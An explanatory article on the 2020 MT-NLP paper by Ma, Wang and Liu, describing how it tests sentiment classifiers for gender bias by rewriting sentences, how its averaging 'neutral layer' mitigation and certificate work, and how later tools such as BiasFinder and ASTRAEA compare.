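# Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020)

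## The problem: finding bias in a text classifier without an answer key

*Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (2020), a paper that Pingchuan Ma, Shuai Wang and Jin Liu presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), describes how to test for and reduce unfair bias in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computing that deals with human language. Its testing tool, MT-NLP, rewrites a sentence so that only a sensitive attribute such as gender changes, then gives both versions to a text classifier. If the classifier labels them differently, MT-NLP reports a fairness violation. The method for reducing bias averages the classifier's outputs over the original sentence and its rewritten copies, with a provable bound on how far the averaged scores can differ between versions.

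Ma and colleagues test their method only on sentiment analysis. A sentiment classifier takes a text, such as a film review, and returns a score for each of a few labels, usually positive and negative and sometimes neutral. The label with the highest score is its prediction. In *BiasFinder*, a later paper on the same problem, Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021) list uses of sentiment analysis in politics, finance, business, education and healthcare, and note that Microsoft and Google both offer it to software developers as an online service. The classifiers learn from text that people wrote, so they can also learn any associations between groups of people and emotions in that text.

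A wrong label on a film review does little harm, but Ma and colleagues worry about the use of such models in more serious decisions. They cite credit scoring, insurance and loan assessment, and the spread of machine learning into hiring. If a lender's model assesses written statements and its output changes when "he" becomes "she", two applicants whose statements are otherwise identical get different treatment. None of the paper's experiments involves a loan or a job, so the link to those decisions is an inference from one kind of text classifier to others that learn in the same way.

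### Testing without an oracle

Ordinary software testing compares a program's output with the correct output. Testers call a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect a "test oracle". In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck, because tools can generate many test inputs but very often a person still has to check whether each output is right. For sentiment analysis, someone would have to read every generated sentence and decide whether it is positive.

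Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking outputs against each other. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* after noticing that testers usually do nothing more with a test once a program has passed it. They proposed using passed tests to build new ones. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links run in both directions. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But the distance from c to a must equal the distance from a to c, and if the path runs through b, it must also equal the distance from c to b plus the distance from b to a. In their worked example, a program with a known bug returns a distance of 34 from c to a, which looks plausible. Running the reversed query and the two partial ones exposes the error without the tester needing to know the true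 distance.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sine function. A tester may not know the value of sin(0.4), but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. If a program's outputs for 0.4 and π − 0.4 (about 2.7416) differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. A rule that must hold between the outputs for related inputs is called a metamorphic relation. Segura, Fraser and Sanchez (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, describe the general procedure as transforming an input and observing how the output "morphs".

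A metamorphic relation can show that a program is wrong, but not that it is right. A program that returned 0 for every x would satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x). Barr and colleagues therefore treat metamorphic testing as a source of partial oracles. A classifier that labelled every sentence "positive" would likewise pass any fairness test of this type, even though it would be useless.

### The fairness relation

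In the paper's notation, M is the model, x is a sentence, and M(x) is the list of scores that the model gives to the possible labels. The expression argmax M(x) picks out the label with the highest score. The user chooses a sensitive attribute A, such as gender, which contains groups such as male and female. MT-NLP then swaps or inserts one word in x so that the sentence refers to a different group within A. The result is a mutation, x′. The metamorphic relation is

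argmax M(x) = argmax M(x′)

for every mutation x′ of x. When a mutation breaks it, Ma and colleagues call x and x′ a pair of discriminatory inputs, which is the same thing as a fairness violation. Nobody has to know whether the review was positive or negative. The two labels ought to match, and they don't.

The relation compares only labels, so the number of violations doesn't show how much the word swaps changed the model's scores. Suppose a model scores the original sentence 0.52 positive and 0.48 negative, and the mutation 0.49 and 0.51. The scores have hardly moved, but the label has flipped, so the pair is a violation. If a swap lowers another sentence's positive score from 0.95 to 0.55, the effect is much larger, but the label stays positive and the test records no violation. In *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) instead report a violation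 whenever the outputs for the two inputs differ by more than a threshold γ, which the user sets.

The relation also assumes that the swapped word should not affect the answer, which is not always true. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) gives the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should get very different sentiment scores. Ma and colleagues test only gender, and replacing "uncle" with "aunt" in a film review is much safer.

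### Individuals and groups

*Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), sorts the common definitions of fairness into two families. Individual fairness requires similar outcomes for similar individuals. Group fairness compares rates, such as the share of men and the share of women who get a favourable outcome. The relation above concerns individual fairness because it compares the model's outputs for two sentences that differ only in the gender of the person mentioned.

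A model can satisfy one definition and fail the other. Suppose each of 100 reviews has two versions, one about a man and one about a woman, and the classifier labels them as follows.

| | Woman's version positive | Woman's version negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Man's version positive** | 40 | 10 |
| **Man's version negative** | 10 | 40 |

Fifty of the men's versions and fifty of the women's are labeled positive, so comparing the rates shows no bias. Yet for 20 of the 100 reviews, the label depends on the person's gender. The rates match because the bias favors men in some of these reviews and women in others.

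A classifier that ignores gendered words completely never violates the relation, because no swap can change its output. But if 60 of 100 real reviews about men are favourable and only 40 of 100 about women are, an accurate one will label 60% of the first group positive and 40% of the second, and a comparison of rates will flag it.

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, measured the first kind of mismatch in real software. They examined a decision tree that predicted income from census data and was designed to avoid gender discrimination. The gap between the rates for men and women was only 0.52%, but changing only the recorded gender flipped the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. They also proved that, across all possible inputs, the gap between groups cannot exceed the share of inputs whose outcome flips. The second mismatch can therefore arise only in a particular sample,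 where gender happens to be correlated with something else the model uses.

Definitions of individual fairness also differ in what they change about a person. Counterfactual fairness, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues define it, involves placing the person in another group and adjusting everything that would have been different as a result. Causal fairness, the version that Galhotra and colleagues use, involves changing only the sensitive attribute. MT-NLP changes one word, which puts it closer to causal fairness, although Asyrofi and colleagues present essentially the same relation as a form of counterfactual fairness. The difference matters in longer texts. If "Jake" becomes "Julia" in one sentence and the next sentence still has "he", the two versions of the text differ in coherence as well as in gender.

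### Fairness testing before 2020

Automated fairness testing was a young field when MT-NLP appeared. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that 89% of the field's publications dated from 2019 or later. The early tools worked on tables, in which each row is a person and each column an attribute. Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, which takes a description of the valid inputs, generates random records, changes the sensitive column and compares the tested program's outputs before and after the change. They saw that this needs no separate oracle, because the test only checks whether the two outputs are equal.

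Random sampling is a poor way to find bias confined to a small region of the input space. Aequitas, a tool by Udeshi and colleagues, therefore samples at random until it finds a discriminatory record, then looks for more nearby by making small changes to the non-sensitive columns, typically adding or subtracting one. This works because common models respond smoothly to small changes, so the neighbours of a discriminatory record are likely to be discriminatory too. Up to 70% of the inputs it generated exposed bias, and retraining on them reduced the share of discriminatory inputs by as much as 94% for some models. Udeshi and colleagues also explain that deleting the sensitive column does not solve the problem, because other columns often encode the same information. For example, a home address can reveal ethnicity in a segregated city.

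Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues at IBM Research in India took a third approach in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) and *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019). They approximated a model's behaviour around a single input with a simple decision tree. Their tool takes the conditions along the input's path through the tree, reverses one of them, and solves for a new input that should take a different path. In the 2018 experiments, this produced 3.72 times as many successful test cases as the best earlier method.

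None of this transfers directly to text. A tester can change the value in a table's gender column, but in a sentence gender may be indicated by a word like "actress" or "uncle", a first name or a pronoun. A tool has to find these words before it can change them.

The standard resource for text was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote by hand for *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). It has 8,640 English sentences built from 11 templates. Every template has a slot for a person, which can be filled with any of 40 first names or 20 phrases in pairs, such as "my mother" and "my father". The names are split equally between women and men, and between names common among African Americans and names common among European Americans. Seven templates also have a slot for one of 20 emotion words, as in "The conversation with my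 mom was heartbreaking", and yield 1,200 sentences each. The other four, such as "I saw my father in the market", have no emotion word and yield 60 each.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the corpus through 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a 2018 competition. The systems predicted the intensity of an emotion, or of positive sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the entries gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender. For race, the share was about 76% to 92%. Most systems followed a stereotype, predicting more anger, fear and sadness for sentences with African American names and more joy for those with European American names. The differences were usually small, averaging at most 0.03, although the difference for a single pair of sentences reached 0.34. A typical shift would flip a label only when a sentence was already close to the dividing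 line between labels.

The 2020 survey *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* notes that the corpus covers only gender and race, and Asyrofi and colleagues argue that its sentences may be too short and simple to reveal much of the bias in a system. Ma and colleagues object to the handwritten lists because somebody has to think of each pair, such as "he" and "she", and the test will miss any bias linked to a word nobody listed.

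Prabhakaran and colleagues had already moved from templates to natural text. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four collections, replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, and measured how the scores changed. Their toxicity model, which rates how abusive a comment is, gave 0.90 to "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 to "I hate Rihanna". Changing the name could change the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments that counted as toxic, depending on the cut-off. But the replacements still came from a fixed list of names.

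To fill this gap, Ma and colleagues wanted to test ordinary sentences and find the replacement words automatically, both with black-box access, meaning that the tester can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot see its weights, code or training data. Testing tools for tabular data already worked this way, but black-box access matters more for reducing bias than for testing. Existing ways to reduce bias in NLP models, such as adding balanced training data, required retraining, and a customer of a commercial sentiment service cannot retrain the model behind it.

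Ma and colleagues describe MT-NLP as "the first automated framework to identify and mitigate unfair predictions of NLP models". The claim is fair for the combination, but the individual parts already existed. In 2019, Prabhakaran and colleagues suggested that someone without the means to retrain a model could average its scores over the altered sentences. They did not develop the idea or give a bound on how far the averaged scores could still differ.

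## How MT-NLP rewrites sentences, and what it found

MT-NLP uses a grammar tagger, a graph of general knowledge and a table of word vectors to find the words to change. The made-up sentence "The actor saluted the soldiers" illustrates the steps.

### From one sentence to many

The generator first labels each word with its part of speech and keeps the nouns, here "actor" and "soldiers". It then identifies which nouns refer to people, since changing "pen" to "pencil" would not test fairness. To do this, it uses ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph whose nodes are words or phrases and whose labelled links describe how the nodes are related. An IsA link means that one thing is a kind of another, and each link has a confidence weight.

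A noun counts as a person if a path of at most two IsA links, each with a weight above 1.0, leads from it to "human", "people", "person", "human adult" or "employee". "Terrorist" links directly to "human", while "policewoman" takes two steps. Ma and colleagues chose those five entries by hand, along with some non-human words that let the search stop early. The method therefore involves a little manual work, but it doesn't require anyone to pair words such as "actor" and "actress".

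Analogy mutation replaces a person noun with its counterpart in another group. Spelling rules are too unreliable for finding these counterparts. Changing "er" to "ress" turns "waiter" into "waitress" but doesn't work for "actor". Ma and colleagues instead use word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The differences between vectors often capture relations between words. For example, the difference between "male" and "female" is roughly the same as the difference between "actor" and "actress".

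The generator follows the IsA links backwards from "gender" to collect its groups, which include "male" and "female". It finds the group whose vector is closest to that of "actor", which should be "male", and assumes that the noun belongs there. For every other group, it subtracts the old group's vector from the noun's and adds the new one. If W stands for a word's vector, the calculation for "female" is

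W(female) + W(actor) − W(male) ≈ W(actress)

and the word that matches the result replaces "actor" in the sentence. With religion as the attribute, the same arithmetic can turn "church" into "mosque".

Active mutation inserts an adjective before nouns that don't indicate a gender, so that one copy of the sentence has "male soldiers" and another has "female soldiers". To avoid phrases like "female actor", it skips any noun that has an IsA link to one of the groups. It also skips nouns that already have an adjective in front.

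A fluency filter then removes mutations that read unnaturally, using a metric that Ge, Wei and Zhou proposed in 2018 for grammar correction. The metric scores a sentence by the probability a language model assigns to its words. Ma and colleagues don't report the filter's cut-off or how many mutations it rejected. Finally, MT-NLP runs the classifier on the original and the remaining mutations, and counts a fairness violation each time a mutation's label differs from the original's.

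The published algorithm applies the vector arithmetic to every person noun, even neutral ones like "soldiers" that have no male or female counterpart. The result could be the same word or a loosely related one. If "soldiers" became "nurses", the sentence would still be fluent and pass the filter, but it would differ from the original in more than gender.

### The experiment

Ma and colleagues took 20,000 IMDB film reviews from the test portion of the Large Movie Review dataset and used gender as the only sensitive attribute. The generator found at least one person noun in 17,165 of the reviews. It made 174,183 mutations from these, 30,859 by analogy and 143,324 by inserting an adjective. That is about ten per review, though one review had 116. This took roughly 28 hours. The speed depended largely on the network connection, because ConceptNet ran on a remote server.

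Ma, Wang and Liu tested three commercial sentiment services and two models they trained on IMDB reviews. One of these models was a small convolutional neural network (CNN), and the other was logistic regression, a simple statistical method, applied to counts of the words in each review. The services limit input length and could process only some of the mutations. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

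| Model | Mutations tested | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 28,425 | 197 | 0.69% |
| Google | 30,504 | 140 | 0.46% |
| Microsoft | 28,721 | 104 | 0.36% |
| CNN | 174,183 | 1,111 | 0.64% |
| Logistic regression | 174,183 | 1,322 | 0.76% |

MT-NLP found 2,874 violations in total, 441 of them in the commercial services. Ma and colleagues point out that they found more in the local models, but they also ran about six times as many tests on those models. At Amazon's rate, 174,183 tests would have produced about 1,207 violations, more than the CNN had. Google and Microsoft have lower rates than the local models, but even this comparison is rough because the services processed only the shorter texts, in which a single word makes up a larger share of the input.

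Violations are also counted per mutation, not per review. A review with 116 mutations could contribute up to 116 violations if its original label was unstable. The paper has no figure for how many different reviews were involved.

In one violation, a character in a film travels to Los Angeles to see "his uncle". When MT-NLP changed "uncle" to "aunt", Amazon's label went from negative to positive. In another, a reviewer's favourites are "the O'Reily brothers", and changing "brothers" to "sisters" moved Microsoft's label from positive to negative. The female version got the better label only in the first case. Ma and colleagues don't report which gender got the better label more often, so the results can't show whether any of the five models favours men or women overall.

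Most violations in the commercial services came from analogy mutations, while both kinds of mutation produced many in the local models. Ma and colleagues suggest that the services remove certain sensitive adjectives, such as "girly", before classifying a text, but this is a guess because they could not inspect the systems. The services' models may instead be less sensitive to an extra adjective.

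### What a flipped label proves

A violation doesn't show that gender was the reason for the flipped label.

The problem is clearest for active mutation, which produced 82% of the test inputs. In Ma and colleagues' example, the CNN changed its label from positive to negative when "Union soldiers" became "Union male soldiers". This test compared a text with no stated gender to one about men. If "Union female soldiers" also made the label negative, the classifier would be treating men and women alike, yet MT-NLP would record two violations. Comparing the male and female versions with each other would avoid this, but the algorithm compares each mutation only with the original.

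"Union male soldiers" is also awkward English. Presumably the tagger treated "Union" as a noun, so the rule against adding a second adjective didn't apply. The fluency filter evidently missed this example, and a classifier might react to the odd wording. A fluency filter also can't be relied on to catch sentences that are grammatical but make no sense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a simple gender swap that produces a man with hot flashes caused by menopause. Such cases are probably rare in film reviews, but they matter in medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess emergency patients, excludes 22 cases from its gender comparisons because they involve pregnancy or conditions such as prostate or ovarian complaints.

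Even a sensible mutation can flip a label for reasons unrelated to gender. If a classifier is almost evenly divided between positive and negative, replacing any word may change its label. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, a set of methods for testing language software, and applied it to the same three commercial services. Some of its tests check that the output stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter. In one, they replaced words with synonyms in pairs of questions, and two models trained to recognise questions with the same meaning failed about 13% of the time. This figure is not a baseline for film reviews, because the task was different and the texts were much shorter. But it shows that small changes can affect a model's output far more often than they did in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where all the rates were below 1%.

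The paper reports no control test of how often changes unrelated to gender flip the label. Ma and colleagues could have replaced "uncle" with "grandfather", for example, or inserted "tall" before "soldiers". If such changes flipped the label as often as the gendered ones, there would be no reason to blame gender. The paper also reports no human ratings of the mutations.

Later studies have added such controls. *EQUITRIAGE* includes a test that replaces a patient's name with another of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". *Compared to What?* (2026) compares each gender edit with a paraphrase that changes the same percentage of the text, because a gender edit that alters 3% of a text will look harmless next to a paraphrase that alters 20%. When language models answered triage questions in that study, the effects of gender edits were statistically indistinguishable from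 those of the matched paraphrases. The models and task were very different from those of 2020, so this result doesn't show that the 2,874 violations were noise, but a count of flipped labels without a control can't rule that out.

The violations still matter whether the cause is a learned stereotype or general instability, since either way someone can get a worse result because a text says "aunt". But the two causes need different repairs. Balancing the training data by gender might remove a stereotype without making the classifier more stable.

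### BiasFinder

MT-NLP's generator checks only nouns and doesn't change pronouns, so it may replace "actor" with "actress" but leave "he" in the next sentence. Asyrofi and colleagues built BiasFinder to change all references to a person together.

To do this, BiasFinder uses coreference resolution, which finds all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. In a review that praises Drew Barrymore and says "she plays her part well", it links the name to "she" and "her". BiasFinder replaces all three with placeholders to make a template, then fills in a male name with "he" and "his", or a female name with "she" and "her". By default it uses 30 common American names for each gender. It can also replace gendered nouns, such as "guy" in "that guy from Blade Runner", using a handwritten list of 22.

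Coreference tools make mistakes, such as treating two mentions of one person as two people. BiasFinder therefore accepts a text only if it finds exactly one person and can replace every reference to them. Under these conditions, BiasFinder created 3,015 templates from the IMDB data and used them to generate 153,866 texts. MT-NLP generated 285,976 mutations from the same dataset.

Asyrofi and colleagues tested both tools on five sentiment classifiers built from transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They also used the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the handwritten set of test sentences. On IMDB reviews, BiasFinder produced 42,349 violations across the five classifiers, the corpus 22,942, and MT-NLP 4,530. On Twitter posts, BiasFinder produced 124,417, MT-NLP 4,028, and the corpus 2,110.

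BiasFinder and MT-NLP count violations differently, so finding nine times as many on IMDB doesn't show that BiasFinder is nine times as effective. BiasFinder compares every male version of a template with every female version and counts each pair with different labels. Suppose a template has 30 versions of each gender, and the classifier labels all of them positive except one female version. That version's label differs from those of all 30 male versions, so BiasFinder counts 30 violations. If the classifier labelled all the male versions positive and all the female ones negative, the count would be 900. MT-NLP compares each mutation with a single original, so one mutation can add only one violation.

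The example also shows that BiasFinder has a version of the control problem. If 29 of the 30 female versions get the same label as the male ones, the remaining one probably differs because of its name, not gender. BiasRV, a 2021 tool by Yang and colleagues that Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, builds on BiasFinder and handles this better. It checks whether the distribution of labels across all versions of a text is similar for the two groups, so a single unusual name has little effect.

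The evidence on fluency is easier to interpret. Asyrofi and colleagues had two native English speakers rate 384 randomly chosen gender mutations from each tool, without knowing which tool had made them. The scale ran from 1 (the changed part was absurd or inconsistent) to 3 (it was natural and fit the rest of the text). MT-NLP averaged 2.03 and BiasFinder 2.61. The raters agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One rater was stricter than the other, but both rated MT-NLP more than half a point below BiasFinder.

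An average of 2.03 corresponds to text that looks natural but is partly inconsistent or contains redundant words, so many of MT-NLP's mutations must have had visible flaws despite the fluency filter. Asyrofi and colleagues warn that a classifier may change its label because of poor fluency rather than bias. However, they sampled from all the mutations, not just those that caused violations, so the ratings can't show how many violations were due to bad writing.

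BiasFinder has similar trouble with attributes other than gender. Its mutations for occupation averaged only 1.77, partly because many jobs don't fit the sentence around them. In one review, BiasFinder changed the "driver of the tour car" to the "secretary of the tour car".

### ASTRAEA

*ASTRAEA* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) generates its own sentences instead of altering existing text. It uses a grammar, a set of rules that specify which words and phrases can fill each position in a sentence. The tool chooses at random among the options, then produces versions that differ only in the sensitive word. One pair was "The CEO feels enraged" and "The cleaner feels enraged". Google's service gave the first a score of −0.7, which is correctly negative, and the second a positive score of 0.6.

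ASTRAEA first runs a round of random tests and calculates how often each word appeared in violations. In the second round, it chooses words with high error rates more often. On Google's service, the second round produced 2,172 violations from 17,713 inputs (about 12%). Soremekun and colleagues compare this with the 140 out of 30,504 that Ma and colleagues reported, and conclude that ASTRAEA finds violations at up to 26 times that rate.

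Much of that gap may come from differences in the test material. ASTRAEA's sentences are short, so one word can strongly affect the score, whereas MT-NLP changed one word in a whole review. ASTRAEA also tested for bias related to race and occupation, and some of its gender tests compared words that are not counterparts, such as "father" and "girlfriend". A high failure rate on such sentences is weak evidence of how often the service would fail on real reviews.

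The grammars also reintroduce two problems of handwritten word lists, manual work and gaps in coverage. Soremekun and colleagues say that writing the first grammar took 30 to 45 minutes and adapting it to a new task took another 10 to 15. They consider this easier than collecting the thousands of valid sentences that MT-NLP needs to start.

Writing grammars does give the authors more control over what the sentences say. They also asked 205 people to rate 30 sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 10 (perfectly sensible). The ten human-written sentences averaged 7.8 and the twenty from ASTRAEA averaged 6.3. Unlike Asyrofi and colleagues, they separated the ASTRAEA sentences that had caused violations from those that had not. The ten that caused violations scored 6.5 and the other ten 6.1. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that ASTRAEA's violations came from its least sensible sentences.

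## How the mitigation works, and what its certificate guarantees

To reduce violations without retraining the model, Ma and colleagues add a "neutral layer" after it. For each incoming sentence, the layer sends the model the sentence and its mutations, and returns a weighted average of the scores. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the weights and the "certificate", which is a provable limit on how far the averaged scores can differ.

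### Certified robustness and randomized response

Certified robustness comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. For instance, a small sticker on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read the sign as a yield sign. Researchers broke most early defences soon after they appeared. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the prediction. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) built one for images using differential privacy, a framework for publishing results from a database without revealing much about any single record. It adds randomness so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, added random noise inside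 a neural network, and proved a limit on how much the average output could change when someone altered the image.

The weights come from randomized response, a survey method that S. L. Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive questions. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails. A "yes" then doesn't show that the person's true answer is "yes", but researchers can still estimate the true rate because they know the chance of a forced "yes". *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) analyses a form with any number of possible answers. The respondent is e^ε times as likely to give the true answer as each of the others, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0 every answer is equally likely, and at a large ε the respondent nearly always tells the truth.

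The neutral layer has k + 1 possible answers, the original sentence and its k mutations. The layer calculates the average score that random picking would produce, rather than picking one at random. It can calculate this average exactly because there are only a few versions. Lecuyer and colleagues had to estimate their average from repeated random draws and allow for sampling error.

### The averaging rule and its bound

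A model f is (ε, k)-fair for a sentence if there is a set of k mutations such that

f(x) ≤ e^ε f(x′)

for any two versions x and x′ among the sentence and those mutations. The inequality applies to each label's score separately. It also works in both directions, since x and x′ can trade places. At ε = 0, all versions must have identical scores. At ε = 0.1, no score can be more than about 10.5% above the corresponding score for another version.

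If M is the original model, the neutral layer achieves this with

f(x) = (e^ε M(x) + Σ M(x′)) / (e^ε + k)

where the sum runs over the k other versions. This form of the rule is a reconstruction from the formula that Kairouz and colleagues give and from the proof in the 2020 paper, so the original notation may differ.

The proof is short. Take one label, let yᵢ be the model's score for version i, and let T be the total of the scores for all k + 1 versions. The rule then becomes

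f(xᵢ) = (T + (e^ε − 1) yᵢ) / (e^ε + k)

The denominator is the same for every version, so it cancels when one smoothed score is divided by another:

f(xᵢ) / f(xⱼ) = (T + (e^ε − 1) yᵢ) / (T + (e^ε − 1) yⱼ)

If no score is negative, yᵢ is at most T and yⱼ is at least zero, so the numerator is at most e^ε T and the denominator is at least T. The ratio is therefore at most e^ε, and the same argument works for every label.

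Subtracting the two smoothed scores shows what happens to the gap between versions:

f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ) = (yᵢ − yⱼ) × (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + k)

The table gives the weights and the remaining gap for a sentence with ten mutations, which is close to the average in the experiment.

| ε | Weight on the version submitted | Weight on each other version | Share of the original gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
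| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 1.8 | 37.7% | 6.2% | 31.5% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 0.005% | 99.95% |

### When the label still flips

Suppose a film review mentions "the soldiers" and a classifier with two labels scores the review 0.60 positive. MT-NLP mutates the phrase to "the female soldiers", which scores 0.45, and "the male soldiers", which scores 0.55. The female version falls below 0.5, so its label is negative and the pair is a violation.

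At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. The smoothed score of the original is (1.105 × 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.55) / 3.105, or about 0.536. The female version gets 0.531 and the male version 0.534. All three are now positive, so the violation is gone. At ε = 10, the smoothed scores are almost exactly the original ones, so the female version is negative again and the violation returns.

Now suppose the three scores are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.51. At ε = 0.1, the original gets 0.503 and the female version 0.496. These differ by about 1.4%, well within the limit of 10.5%, but fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so the label still flips even though the certificate holds.

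Smoothing can even create a violation. With scores of 0.70 for the original, 0.28 for the female version and 0.51 for the male version, only the female version disagrees with the original. At ε = 0.1 the smoothed scores are 0.504, 0.489 and 0.497, so the male version now disagrees too.

A flip is impossible if the top label has a large enough lead. Lecuyer and colleagues prove how large the lead must be. In the simplest case, the top smoothed score must be more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. Switching to another version can divide the top score by at most e^ε and multiply the runner-up's by at most e^ε, so the top label stays on top. With two labels whose scores add up to 1, the top score must exceed 0.55 at ε = 0.1, 0.88 at ε = 1 and 0.97 at ε = 1.8. The theorem in the 2020 paper has no such condition. It limits differences in scores, but Ma and colleagues count violations by differences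 in labels.

Lecuyer and colleagues needed a theorem because an attacker can alter an image in too many ways to check individually. A sentence with ten mutations has eleven versions, including the original. The neutral layer already has the model's output for each, so it could calculate all eleven smoothed labels and check whether they match. Setting ε to 0 would guarantee matching labels across the set with the same number of queries. A higher ε is usually chosen to give more weight to the sentence the user submitted, but with ten mutations, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 increases that weight only from 9.1% to 10.0%.

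### The results

Ma and colleagues applied the neutral layer to all five models from the testing experiment and counted the remaining violations. At ε = 0.1, smoothing removed more than 98% of the original violations on average. This fits the arithmetic above, since smoothing leaves such a small gap between versions that the prediction can still flip only when the average is very close to the dividing line.

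At ε = 10, smoothing removed 99.3% of the violations from Google's service, 10.6% from Microsoft's, and none from Amazon's or the two local models. Google returns a single number whose sign gives the label, and a text is "neutral" only if the number is exactly zero. Most of the violations there involved a switch from positive or negative to neutral, so any small shift away from zero fixed them. Suppose a mutation scores 0 while the original and nine other mutations each score 0.1. At ε = 10, the mutation's smoothed score is about 0.00005, so its label changes to positive and matches the original's, although its score has hardly changed. The same effect would cause a truly neutral text to be labelled positive if its mutations had even slightly positive scores.

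For comparison, Ma and colleagues retrained the logistic regression model on the original data plus mutations, a method known as adversarial training. This removed 76.6% of its violations. Smoothing did better for any ε below 1.8. But adversarial training requires extra computation only during training, so the retrained model needs only one query per text.

Smoothing needs k + 1 queries for a text with k mutations. Reviews had 10.2 mutations on average, so a typical review needs about eleven queries, and the review with the most mutations needs 117. Ma and colleagues point out that the queries can run in parallel, so the user need not wait eleven times as long, but a customer who pays per request would still pay for all of them. A live service would also have to generate new mutations for each text before running the queries. The experiment reused those from the testing phase, which had taken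 about five seconds per review.

The paper doesn't report the models' accuracy after smoothing. This is a significant gap, because at ε = 0.1 about 90% of the result for a typical review comes from rewritten copies, many with awkward inserted adjectives. The violation counts do limit how many labels smoothing can change. If a model gives a review and all its mutations the same label, their weighted average has that label too, so only a review with at least one violation can change label. The CNN had 1,111 violations, so at most 1,111 of the 20,000 reviews (5.6%) could get a new label. For logistic regression the maximum is 6.6%. The real figures are probably much lower, since one review can have several violations and a few mutations with a different label will seldom outweigh the rest.

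### Gaps between the proof and real use

The proof compares versions that share one set of mutations, but real users submit their texts separately. If two loan applicants' statements differ by one word, MT-NLP generates a separate set from each statement, and the sets may not match. In the earlier example, the original review mentions "the soldiers", and MT-NLP creates the male and female versions from it. If someone submits "the female soldiers" directly, MT-NLP doesn't insert another adjective because the noun already has one. Unless the word-vector step produces a replacement for "soldiers", MT-NLP has no mutations to average, so the female version keeps its score of 0.45, the male version keeps 0.55, and their labels differ.

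Ma and colleagues don't discuss this case, and their results don't cover it because they smoothed every version with the set made from the original. A generator that produced the same set from every version would solve the problem. BiasFinder's placeholder templates come closer to this.

The certificate also covers only the mutations that MT-NLP generates. It gives no assurance about a change from "he" to "she", because the generator doesn't change pronouns. Ma and colleagues write that a higher k gives more confidence in the stated ε. More mutations do dilute the effect of any single word, but even a hundred noun mutations wouldn't test the effect of changing a pronoun. The definition requires only that some set of k mutations satisfies the inequality, not that the set is representative.

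The proof also needs scores of zero or more, and Google's can be negative. If a sentence scores 0.1 and its only mutation scores −0.1, smoothing at ε = 0.1 gives about 0.005 and −0.005. The inequality then fails, because a positive number can't be less than or equal to a positive multiple of a negative one. Shifting the scores to a range from 0 to 1 would restore the guarantee, but the paper's evaluation doesn't mention doing this. The 99.3% for Google is therefore a measured result that the certificate doesn't cover.

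### A student re-implementation

At least one outside project has tested the mitigation. In *FairnessNLP*, a course project at the University of Washington, Eaton, Ko and Tang (2021) trained BERT, a transformer language model, to label tweets as positive or negative. They then compared smoothing with other ways to reduce bias, including counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and Sent-Debias. CDA adds a copy of each training example with the gendered words swapped. Sent-Debias removes the component associated with gender from the model's internal representation of a sentence.

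| Model | Violations without smoothing | Violations with smoothing | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 63 | 51 | 90.0% | 94.5% |
| Sent-Debias | 18 | 20 | 87.2% | 94.6% |
| CDA and Sent-Debias | 16 | 26 | 91.0% | 91.5% |

Smoothing removed only 19% of the standard model's violations, compared with 98% in the original paper, and the count rose when Eaton and colleagues combined it with Sent-Debias. The weighting may be one reason. They report giving the original sentence a weight of 0.1, as they believed Ma and colleagues had done. Under the rule above, that is about right for ten mutations at ε = 0.1, but a tweet is likely to have fewer. With four mutations, the original should have a weight of 0.22. A fixed weight of 0.1 would leave 0.225 for each mutation, so each version would count for less in its own average than any of the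 others. The gap between two versions would then reverse direction and shrink to 12.5% of its size, compared with about 2% under the correct rule.

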